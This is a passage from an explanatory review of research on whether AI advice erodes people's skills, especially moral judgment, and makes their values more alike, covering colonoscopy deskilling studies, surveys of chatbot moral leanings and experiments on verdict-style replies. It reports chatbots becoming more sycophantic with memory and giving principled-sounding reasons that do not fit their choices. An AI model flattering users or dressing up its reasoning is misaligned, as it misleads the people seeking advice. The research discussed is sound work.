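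In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people in the AI group chose how to use it, so they may have differed in ways the pretest didn't measure.

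A temporary drop in effort fits these results better than a loss of skill, because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had also just worked through 11 problems unaided, so it was warmed up for the last three. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers may make ordinary thinking seem unusually slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Either effect could become a habit with daily use, but the researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the drop lasts an hour.

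### Losing a skill already held

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the doctors had the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced and the three months after.

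Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

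The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been working faster. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent searching.

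Another result from the study adds to this doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also lower than the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' unaided searching had deteriorated and that the AI only partly made up for it. But the same figures would appear if the patients or the pace of work had changed and the AI had helped a little.

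Even if the drop was real, the doctors may not have become worse at their job. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors with a reliable detector may spend less attention on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits this idea, although advanced adenomas are rare enough for the study to have missed a change. Three of the researchers replied that their study was designed to generate hypotheses and could not provide definitive conclusions.

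*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the group's odds of finding such a polyp were practically the same before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

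These results are more compatible with the Polish ones than they look. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%, so the Norwegian trial can't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. It had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

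The Polish doctors also worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop was real but temporary. If so, the doctors would have been relaxing their attention, much like the participants who skipped fraction problems, and would have recovered once they knew that AI would not be available. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing, and the Norwegian trial does not justify a stronger conclusion.

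### From polyps and fractions to moral skill

One difference between moral skill and these skills is feedback, and it could make deskilling either more or less likely. In the fraction experiments, the correct solution appeared on screen after every wrong answer, and a programmer whose code fails gets an error message. A man who speaks too harshly to his brother may find out months later or never, and offence is an unreliable sign, because the brother may have needed to hear it. People probably learn less from each moral decision than from each fraction problem, so they may also lose less by handing one over to AI. But if their moral judgment got worse, they would have no falling test score to show it.

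AI could also supply some of the missing feedback. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan describes, participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. Of these trials, this one is the closest to testing moral skill. But the participants did the work themselves, and a person can learn to sound understanding without getting better at deciding what is right.

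The amount of practice AI displaces also matters. In Poland, AI assisted just over half of the examinations in the second period. Few chatbot users hand over close to half of their moral judgments. People decide all day whether to interrupt, admit a small mistake, or be honest about a friend's new haircut, and they rarely ask a chatbot first. Adults who consult one only occasionally therefore get plenty of practice at easy cases. But hard cases are rare, so someone who faces four serious dilemmas a year and takes all of them to a chatbot has given up most of her practice at thinking them through.

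Motivation could make people either more or less likely to think through a moral problem themselves. Participants who skipped a fraction problem lost nothing, but a woman who gives up on resolving a quarrel with her sister may lose the relationship, so she has a much stronger reason to persist. She also has a stronger reason to want someone else to decide, because moral decisions can be painful and leave people open to blame. If quick answers do make thinking feel slow, people might become impatient with moral problems. The woman would still be able to see her sister's side if she thought about it for an hour, but she would no longer take the time.

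The lack of agreed right answers in ethics mainly makes problems harder for researchers and users to detect. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), overreliance on AI is harder to identify in ethical judgments than in medicine or programming. The paper also distinguishes narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic, from broad deskilling across connected abilities such as reasoning, judgment and writing. Slower arithmetic matters little when calculators are reliable, but broad deskilling is more serious because people need those abilities to notice when the AI is wrong.

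The evidence on learning seems to apply best to teenagers. Like the students in Bastani's trial, they are still learning the skill, and they can get answers without doing the work that would teach them. Adults who already have moral skill are more like the experienced doctors, for whom the evidence of lasting loss is weak. Both comparisons give much less reason to worry about people who ask AI for objections or explanations than about people who regularly ask for verdicts and stop there.

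### What research on moral deskilling has measured

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers. Of these, 584 were empirical, and only 21 of those focused on AI. The review found that the literature on moral deskilling, including Vallor's papers, is mostly conceptual and narrative. The researchers looked only for harmful effects and didn't assess the quality of individual studies, so the number of papers they collected doesn't show that technology does more harm than good.

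The review's discussion of moral deskilling mentions one classroom study, Ivanov (2023). It describes the study as quasi-experimental, which normally means that the researcher compared groups without randomly assigning people to them. The review reports "a modest path from AI to development" and describes this as consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection. That description doesn't specify what kind of development the study measured or whether any student became worse at moral judgment. Elsewhere, Žnidarič and colleagues cite the same work among position papers. This evidence is too limited to support a claim that AI causes moral deskilling.

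None of the trials described above tested people's unaided moral judgment before and after a period of AI use. The experiments on moral persuasion recorded people's opinions but didn't measure how well they could form them.

Psychologists have tests for parts of moral skill. In James Rest's Defining Issues Test, people read a dilemma and rank a list of considerations by importance, and they score higher if they favour considerations of principle over self-interest or convention. The list makes the test easy to score, but it also means people don't have to notice the considerations themselves. In the 1980s, Muriel Bebeau and colleagues had dental students listen to recorded scenes from dental practice and respond as if they were the dentist. Raters then judged whether the students had noticed the ethical problems. This is closer to real life, where people have to notice such problems without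 a list.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would need to measure people's moral skill, change how they use AI for several months, take the AI away, and measure the skill again more than once. It should include both adults and older teenagers, because adults could lose skill they already have, while teenagers could develop it more slowly.

Researchers could randomly assign people in each age group to one of three groups for six months. One group would take personal dilemmas to a chatbot that gives a verdict with brief reasons. Another would use the same model, set up to ask for the user's view and then offer considerations on each side. The control group would have a chatbot that helps with recipes, travel and spreadsheets but declines moral questions. Adding a fourth group that took its dilemmas to a human adviser would show whether any harm came from AI in particular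 or from frequent advice of any kind.

Keeping the control group away from AI would be difficult. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the control group used AI anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this with screen recordings, which would be impossible for six months of private life. Researchers running a study that long would have to ask participants to share their usage records, as Fan recommends for studies of learning, and recruit enough people to allow for some cheating.

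Cheating greatly increases the number of people the study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 400. Suppose only 60% of the verdict group regularly ask for verdicts, while 25% of the control group get them from another chatbot. The share of people getting verdicts then differs by only 35 percentage points between the groups, so the average effect shrinks to 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, and each group needs about 3,300 people. A good test at the start would reduce this number, because researchers could compare people with their own earlier scores.

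Each test would need new cases so that people couldn't repeat answers they remembered. The scores also could not depend on which verdict people reached. Otherwise, participants who had merely adopted the chatbot's opinions would appear to have improved or declined, depending on whether the test rewarded those opinions or the opposite ones.

To test whether people notice moral problems, researchers could show them a ten-minute film of an ordinary staff meeting and ask what they would do next if they worked there, without mentioning ethics. The film would include some details that matter morally, such as a trainee who goes quiet when a colleague presents her idea, and others that only look suspicious. The score would need to account for false alarms, because someone who sees wrongdoing everywhere would catch every important detail. A standard measure from the psychology of perception that does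 this is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A person who catches 80% of the important details and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent ones scores about 1.7. Someone who catches 90% but wrongly flags 50% scores only about 1.3, because she is worse at telling the two kinds of detail apart even though she notices more of the important ones.

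To test reasoning, researchers could ask participants to explain their judgment of an unfamiliar case, answer the best objection to it, and then judge a case with the same structure but the roles reversed. Raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would score the explanations for relevance and consistency. The researchers should also record how long participants think before answering and how often they give up. To test action, they could deliberately overpay everyone by £10, make it look like a mistake, and see who reports it. They could also ask a friend of each participant how the participant had handled recent disagreements.

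Participants would take the tests at the start, on the day they lose access to the advisor, and again one month and three months later. This timing would separate the effects that existing studies do not distinguish.

| Result in the verdict group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Below its starting level on the day of removal, back to normal after three months | A temporary drop in effort or attention |
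| Still below its starting level after three months, while the control group is stable | Loss of moral skill |
| No change, while the control group improves | Less learning |
| Lower scores for noticing but not for reasoning | The advice has weakened attention to what matters morally |
| Greater improvement than in the control group | The advice has taught people something |

Even this design wouldn't test the most worrying case, someone who has relied on an AI's verdicts since the age of nine. Six months is too short, and no ethics committee should let researchers assign children to rely on verdicts for years. Researchers could instead ask teenagers who already use chatbots heavily for moral advice to stop, randomly choosing who stops now and who stops six months later. If those who stopped first improved more, that would be evidence that the habit had been holding them back.

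## Are AI systems' values alike, and are people's converging?

The argument that AI advice homogenizes values depends on whether chatbots lean towards similar values and whether the values of the people who consult them are converging. Researchers know much more about the chatbots, because a model can answer a long questionnaire in minutes, while people's values usually take years to change.

### How models rate moral wrongs

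In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies a questionnaire that a nationally representative sample of Americans had answered about ten years earlier. Respondents read 116 short scenes in which someone breaks a moral or social rule, and rate how wrong each act is on a scale from 0 to 4. The moral scenes are based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For example, a boy who laughs at an amputee on the subway violates care, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly.

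The models ranked the types of wrong in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers deliberately train into their models, but did not test this.

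Models also differed between companies. OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. Within almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from that average than smaller ones, placing more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority.

This doesn't show that the models are becoming more alike, since two models can both move away from the average American and still be far apart. The study also compared the models with an average person and left out how widely people differ, which matters more for homogenization. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the companies' average ratings of disloyalty ranged from 1.2 to 1.8, while individual Americans' ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. The companies would differ, but people spread evenly across their chatbots would still hear a narrow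 range of opinion. Kirgis acknowledges that the study had few questions and only one human sample. The models it tested are also several generations old now.

### Choices in everyday dilemmas

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what models choose when someone is deciding what to do, rather than how they rate a stranger's behaviour. It used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums, which covered careers, friendship, advice from men, and advice from women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Three models then had to pick one option in every dilemma.

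The researchers scored each value by its winning rate. If a model chose growth over security in 55% of the dilemmas where they competed, over connection in 62% and over achievement in 51%, growth's winning rate would be the average of the three, 56%. (These percentages are also invented.) Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though they come from both American and Chinese companies. Growth beat security and connection, but did not differ significantly from achievement. The models adjusted to the setting, favouring security more often in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

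This is some of the most direct evidence that different chatbots favour similar values when people ask for advice. Its serious gap is that Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's, so their result cannot show that the models undervalue connection. People tend to write to a friendship forum when a friendship is going badly, so the option that preserves the connection may often be the worse one, and a sensible human adviser might also choose against it most of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single option may serve several values at once, and that their evidence comes from forced choices by a small number of models.

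### The reasons models give

Models can also resemble one another in how they justify their answers. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages by the kind of reason a person gives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one in which a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other language models then sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages.

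| Stages | What the reasons appeal to | AI models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment and self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations, rules and laws | 13% | 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles and universal ethics | 86% | 20% |

The pattern hardly changed across dilemmas or prompt wordings. Some models gave high-minded reasons for choices that better fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism and argue that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners.

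Models that give similar kinds of reasons can still recommend different actions. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so the answer that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property and the answer that he must respect the druggist's rights could both count as Stage 5. The dilemmas are also so famous that the models' training data must have included many discussions of them. Still, the result suggests that users will hear much more about dignity and rights than about what their family expects or what the law requires. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg's scale undervalued reasoning about care and relationships, so a model that scores highly on it may neglect considerations that many people find central.

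### A shared preference for existing policies

In October 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots favour the status quo, based on a journal article by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of the study's prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

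The researchers wrote 24 policy scenarios like this one and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers depended on which chatbot gave them, so all six seem to share the bias toward existing plans. The wider project used nearly 55,000 prompts, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind.

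PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models given moral dilemmas endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

AI models' shared bias towards existing arrangements doesn't push everyone towards the same values. The models would advise a country that already pauses its turbines to continue, and would advise a neighbour that doesn't pause them against starting. Such advice would preserve differences between the two countries and slow change within each. The bias may not extend to personal life, since the models in Chen and colleagues' study tended to choose growth over stability.

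### Are the answers themselves alike?

The best-known claim that models give the same answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical.

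*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these numbers are less striking than they look. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared only answers that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling two answers convergent. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so these shared features don't explain all of the similarity.

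Some of the similarity between models' answers is visible without any software. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. Neither team collected metaphors from people, many of whom would presumably have thought of a river too.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, did compare AI writing with human writing, and on material much closer to moral advice. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums, then had five models from different companies answer the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other essay by the same kind of author (human or AI) in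 that debate made substantially the same one.

A match is more likely in a larger group, so the researchers estimated what share would be unique in samples of equal size, usually five. Suppose nine people wrote for a debate and exactly two made the same argument. If a sample of five includes one of those two, it has a 50% chance of leaving out the other, so that argument counts as half unique.

| Measure | People | AI models |
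|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments among New York Times essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that took a strong side in yes-or-no debates | 76.1% | 63.4% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models, but only two of the nine human writers, argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Other people argued that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that religious purification is about the search for the sacred. Even when the researchers asked the models for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made.

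The contrast is probably smaller in ordinary life, because newspaper editors choose contributors who will disagree, whereas a person's friends may have similar backgrounds and say similar things. For the main arguments, the researchers also used one representative argument per model, which removed any variation among that model's own answers. But the gap between 65% and 3% is still very large, and a preference for moderation is the kind of view that could spread through advice. These results are stronger evidence of similarity than the work on metaphors.

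### Evidence that answers are becoming more varied

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found a more encouraging trend. They asked 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 wordings for each topic. Software split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

The researchers then measured diversity with a formula that ecologists use for species, D = exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of claims in each group. If a system makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of its output and the others 5% each, D is about 1.8, because a reader would mostly see the same claim.

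Answers became more diverse over time in three of the four model families, with some of the largest gains in the newest models. Every system's answers were still less varied than the top results of a Google search. Search scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. (The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16%.) Models that could draw on web pages gave more varied answers, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

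These results concern claims about the world, including facts about historical events and public figures. A chatbot could describe marriage in many ways and still always give the same advice about leaving one. Wright and colleagues also measured variety within each system, so two systems could both score high while making the same claims. Their findings do count against the idea that models inevitably become more uniform as they develop. They also found that, for five of the eight countries checked, the models' claims about national topics matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia, a bias that could matter for values.

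Chatbots from different companies seem to share several moral leanings, though the strength of those leanings varies. Nobody has properly compared this variation with the differences between people.

### What has changed in people's writing

Most of the evidence about people concerns how they write. Sourati and colleagues' best-known figure, a 21–50% drop in the variance of writing complexity, comes from an experiment in which three older models polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, so it doesn't measure a change in the public's own writing. The variance also rose with one combination of model and instruction.

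For the same paper, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, the researchers also followed Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 until as late as November 2024. In all three, writing complexity varied less after ChatGPT's release. Increases in text that appeared to be AI-written predicted later falls in variety for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The variety among abstracts had already been shrinking before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

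In another part of the study, the researchers used software to predict writers' moral values from their texts and compared the predictions with the writers' questionnaire answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.52, the software scored 0.64 on the original texts and 0.58 on versions polished by a language model. Polishing removed about half of the software's advantage over random guessing. It also made the software more likely to attribute strong moral concerns and low empathy to writers, and to label Republicans as Democrats.

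The writers' values had not changed, because a model had only rewritten their old texts. If many people polish their posts and letters with AI, public writing may look more morally uniform than the public is. Readers might then overestimate how widely others share a particular outlook, and researchers who infer values from online text might wrongly conclude that people's values have converged.

In the polishing experiment, 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Heavier use may have a different effect. Jared Perlo's NBC News article *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* describes research in which people who relied heavily on a language model gave answers that differed in meaning from those of people who used it little or not at all. This difference does not by itself show that the heavy users' answers had become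 more like one another's.

The experiment in which AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans comes closer to measuring values, because the Indian participants mentioned fewer local rituals. But someone can leave a ritual out of an essay and still observe it. None of these studies asked people about their moral views before and after a period of using AI, so they show that AI can homogenize expression, but not that it homogenizes values.

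### Chatbots that mirror their users

The studies of models' values mostly tested the models without giving them information about the user. Many people now use chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and a chatbot that adapts to each user could preserve or even widen people's differences.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent about 90 messages on subjects of their choice. The researchers then had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, explain political topics and give personal advice, both with and without a student's conversation history. Students rated how closely the answers reflected their own perspective. The researchers call this mirroring perspective mimesis and distinguish it from sycophancy,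 because a chatbot can describe an issue from a user's viewpoint without flattering or agreeing with her.

Perspective mimesis increased only when the models could infer a student's views from the conversation history. The models described political views at least somewhat accurately for 58% of students, and personality for 88%. Some conversations that were not openly political still led to more mirroring on politics. Sycophancy increased regardless of what the students had talked about. In the personal advice task, the share of overly agreeable answers rose from 59% to 71% for Claude and from 89% to 91% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

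Both kinds of mirroring generally increased more for conservative students and for women. The liberal lean that Kirgis found may explain the political difference. If a model's default answer already matches a liberal student's views, it has less room to adapt to her, while a conservative student's history gives it more to adjust to. If so, memory reduces the default answer's influence most for the people whose views are furthest from it. The study had only 11 conservative or very conservative participants, too few to settle this.

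The researchers measured how the chatbots' answers changed and did not test whether students' own opinions changed. Their results therefore show only that advice can follow the user's view, which is one condition for preserving differences between people. But for about four students in ten, the models' picture of their politics was not even somewhat accurate, and anyone who turns off memory or opens a new account gets the default answer again.

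Trott writes in *Language models and language change* that widespread use of AI might make everyone's language more uniform, or might produce many small varieties, each adapted to a particular user. Trott suggests looking at whether most people use the same uncustomized model and how varied AI text is compared with human text. For moral advice, researchers would also need to know whether customization changes a chatbot's recommendations or only its tone. For example, a chatbot might learn to mention a user's church but still give her the same advice as everyone else.

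### What population data would have to show

To detect convergence in values, researchers would need to repeat the same moral questions over several years and know how much each respondent uses AI for advice. The World Values Survey already asks suitable questions. Its seventh wave covered 19 moral issues, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) used its results for 55 countries from 2017 to 2020. Those answers date from before ChatGPT, so they could be a baseline for later waves that also ask about AI use.

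If AI advice is making people's moral views more alike, the variance of their answers should fall more among heavy users of that advice than among people who seldom use it. A fall across the whole population would prove little, because films, migration and economic change also affect moral views. Suppose the variance drops from 6.0 to 5.1 among heavy users and from 6.0 to 5.7 among the others. It is then 85% of its original value among heavy users and 95% among the others, a fall of about 11% for heavy users relative to the rest (0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89).

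Changes in variance are hard to detect. If views roughly follow a normal curve, a survey that recruits new respondents for each wave needs about 1,300 heavy users and 1,300 others per wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in variance among heavy users relative to the others. For a 5% fall, it needs about 24,000 in each group. Interviewing the same people again would roughly halve these numbers if their answers were correlated at 0.7 between waves. Careless answers add noise, which makes a fall look smaller. When a third of the measured variance is noise, a real fall of 15% looks like 10%. An ordinary national survey could therefore miss a slow convergence for years.

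The direction of the change would help identify its cause. Researchers could put the survey's questions to the main chatbots each year and see whether users' answers move towards the chatbots'. They could also compare people who use different systems. If Kirgis's findings still hold, people who take advice from OpenAI's models should become more lenient about disloyalty than people who started with the same views but use xAI's. People may choose a chatbot that suits their politics, so the comparison would be more convincing if researchers randomly gave participants free subscriptions to one system or another.

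Country averages would not be enough to show whether people's values are converging, because they can hide minority views, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge. Total variance is the variance within countries plus the variance between them, and AI advice could affect each differently. Turks and the Dutch might come to hold more similar views on divorce, on average, while people within each country disagreed as much as ever. In a divided country, chatbots that mirror their users could keep factions apart while making the members of each more alike.

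People can also keep their moral judgments but lose their own reasons for them. To measure this, an interviewer could ask respondents to explain some of their answers aloud, and researchers could count how many gave a reason nobody else in the sample gave, much as Kim and colleagues did with debates. Spoken explanations would be important because respondents might use a chatbot to write theirs.

Researchers would also have to decide what to compare AI advice with. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's measured effect can change from harmful to beneficial depending on what people would have done without it. Without a chatbot, someone might ask friends with very different opinions, or read the most popular reply on a forum that millions of others read too. If everyone in a village used to take their troubles to the same priest, chatbots could make the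 villagers' moral views more varied.

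## Which design choices reduce the risks

Developers could design a chatbot to set out considerations instead of giving a verdict, ask for the user's view before offering anything, argue the other side, or reason from the user's own values. They could also offer several advisors that disagree, or show people how they have been using their current advisor. Some of these designs mainly protect moral skill, others mainly protect variety in people's values, and a design that helps with one can harm the other.

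### How a chatbot's manner affects what people ask

None of this would help much if people asked for rulings whatever the chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues, in their work on oracle use, checked whether they do, using records from a three-week study of sycophancy. Researchers had randomly assigned 1,015 Americans to talk regularly with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. Participants sent 95,405 messages, about 94 each.

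Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The affirming and challenging chatbots therefore received about a quarter more of these requests than the balanced one. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to roughly one extra request per person in three weeks.

People asked the challenging chatbot for verdicts as often as the affirming one, even though it kept contradicting them, so making chatbots tougher on their users is not a solution to oracle use. Over the three weeks, interpreter requests ("what did she mean?") grew with the affirming chatbot, which had made people feel most understood, while evaluator requests ("was I wrong?") grew with the challenging one, which tended to pass judgment. Oracle use as a whole rose significantly only with the affirming chatbot, where its correlation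 with time was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the challenging chatbot and 0.40 for the balanced one. Each correlation seems to come from only about a dozen points in time, so the differences between them could easily be chance. The overall rates are firmer evidence, and they suggest that a chatbot that takes sides invites more requests to take sides.

### Considerations instead of a verdict

Suppose a woman has told her manager that a colleague pads his expenses, and he now faces dismissal. That evening she asks a chatbot, "Was I wrong to report my colleague?" An oracle-style reply might run:

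> No, you weren't wrong. He was taking money that wasn't his, and if you had kept quiet you would have been covering for him. It's natural to feel guilty, but he brought this on himself. If anyone at work mentions it, you can say you followed the policy.

A reply in the other style might run:

> That sounds like a hard evening. It could matter how sure you were, and whether there could have been an innocent explanation. It could also matter whether he should have had a chance to put it right first, although a warning would have given him time to hide it. Your company may have required you to report it, and he may lose far more than he took. Which of these did you think about at the time, and what is making you doubt the decision now?

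The first reply does her reasoning and judging for her and adds a script. The second does part of the reasoning but leaves the judgment to her, so it mainly addresses deskilling. It also avoids giving her the same verdict as thousands of other users, though they may all get the same list of considerations. Such a list isn't necessarily neutral, since the chatbot that Teng and colleagues presented as a neutral ethics coach changed people's ratings without giving a verdict.

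Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of getting models to answer in the second style. The first was to add a description of the user's goal to each prompt, which they tested on seven models with 903 prompts that had originally received oracle-style replies. Telling the model that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone consistently reduced such replies. Saying that the user wanted to build lasting understanding reduced them slightly, and saying that the user wanted an answer as quickly as possible increased them. A vaguer instruction, to work out the user's long-term goals before replying, made no significant difference.

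In a variant of this test, the model chose which of the three goals the user probably had. The three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose getting a quick answer as the goal 49–58% of the time, while four small open models did so no more than 8% of the time. Cheng and colleagues think this may help explain why the commercial models give more oracle-style replies. But many users may in fact want a quick answer.

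The second method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. For each of 6,821 training prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a less oracular reply, and the researchers marked it as preferred over the original. They could do this only with the open models, because it requires changing the model itself. The training worked about as well as the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, so the trained models may partly have learned Gemini's idea of a good non-oracle reply, although its labels agreed substantially with those of two human experts.

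Both methods reduced the apparent quality of replies. The models that cut oracle-style replies the most got the lowest scores from a reward model, which is software that predicts how highly people will rate a reply. The trained models asked more clarifying questions, and they scored lower because their replies were less immediately helpful.

People's choices showed a milder version of the same conflict. In a further test, 198 people each compared ten pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. The half who simply chose the reply they preferred picked the non-oracle one 46% of the time. The rest, who chose the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, picked it 53% of the time.

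Both figures are close to an even split, and the second barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The test also seems to have counted each person's ten choices as independent, which makes a borderline result look stronger than it is. People were also guessing which reply would help them think, which doesn't show that it did. Still, a small, consistent preference for oracle-style replies is enough to shape a model if the developer trains it on millions of ratings. A company that wanted its chatbot to give fewer verdicts would have to ask raters a different question or accept slightly lower ratings than its competitors.

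### Asking for the user's view first

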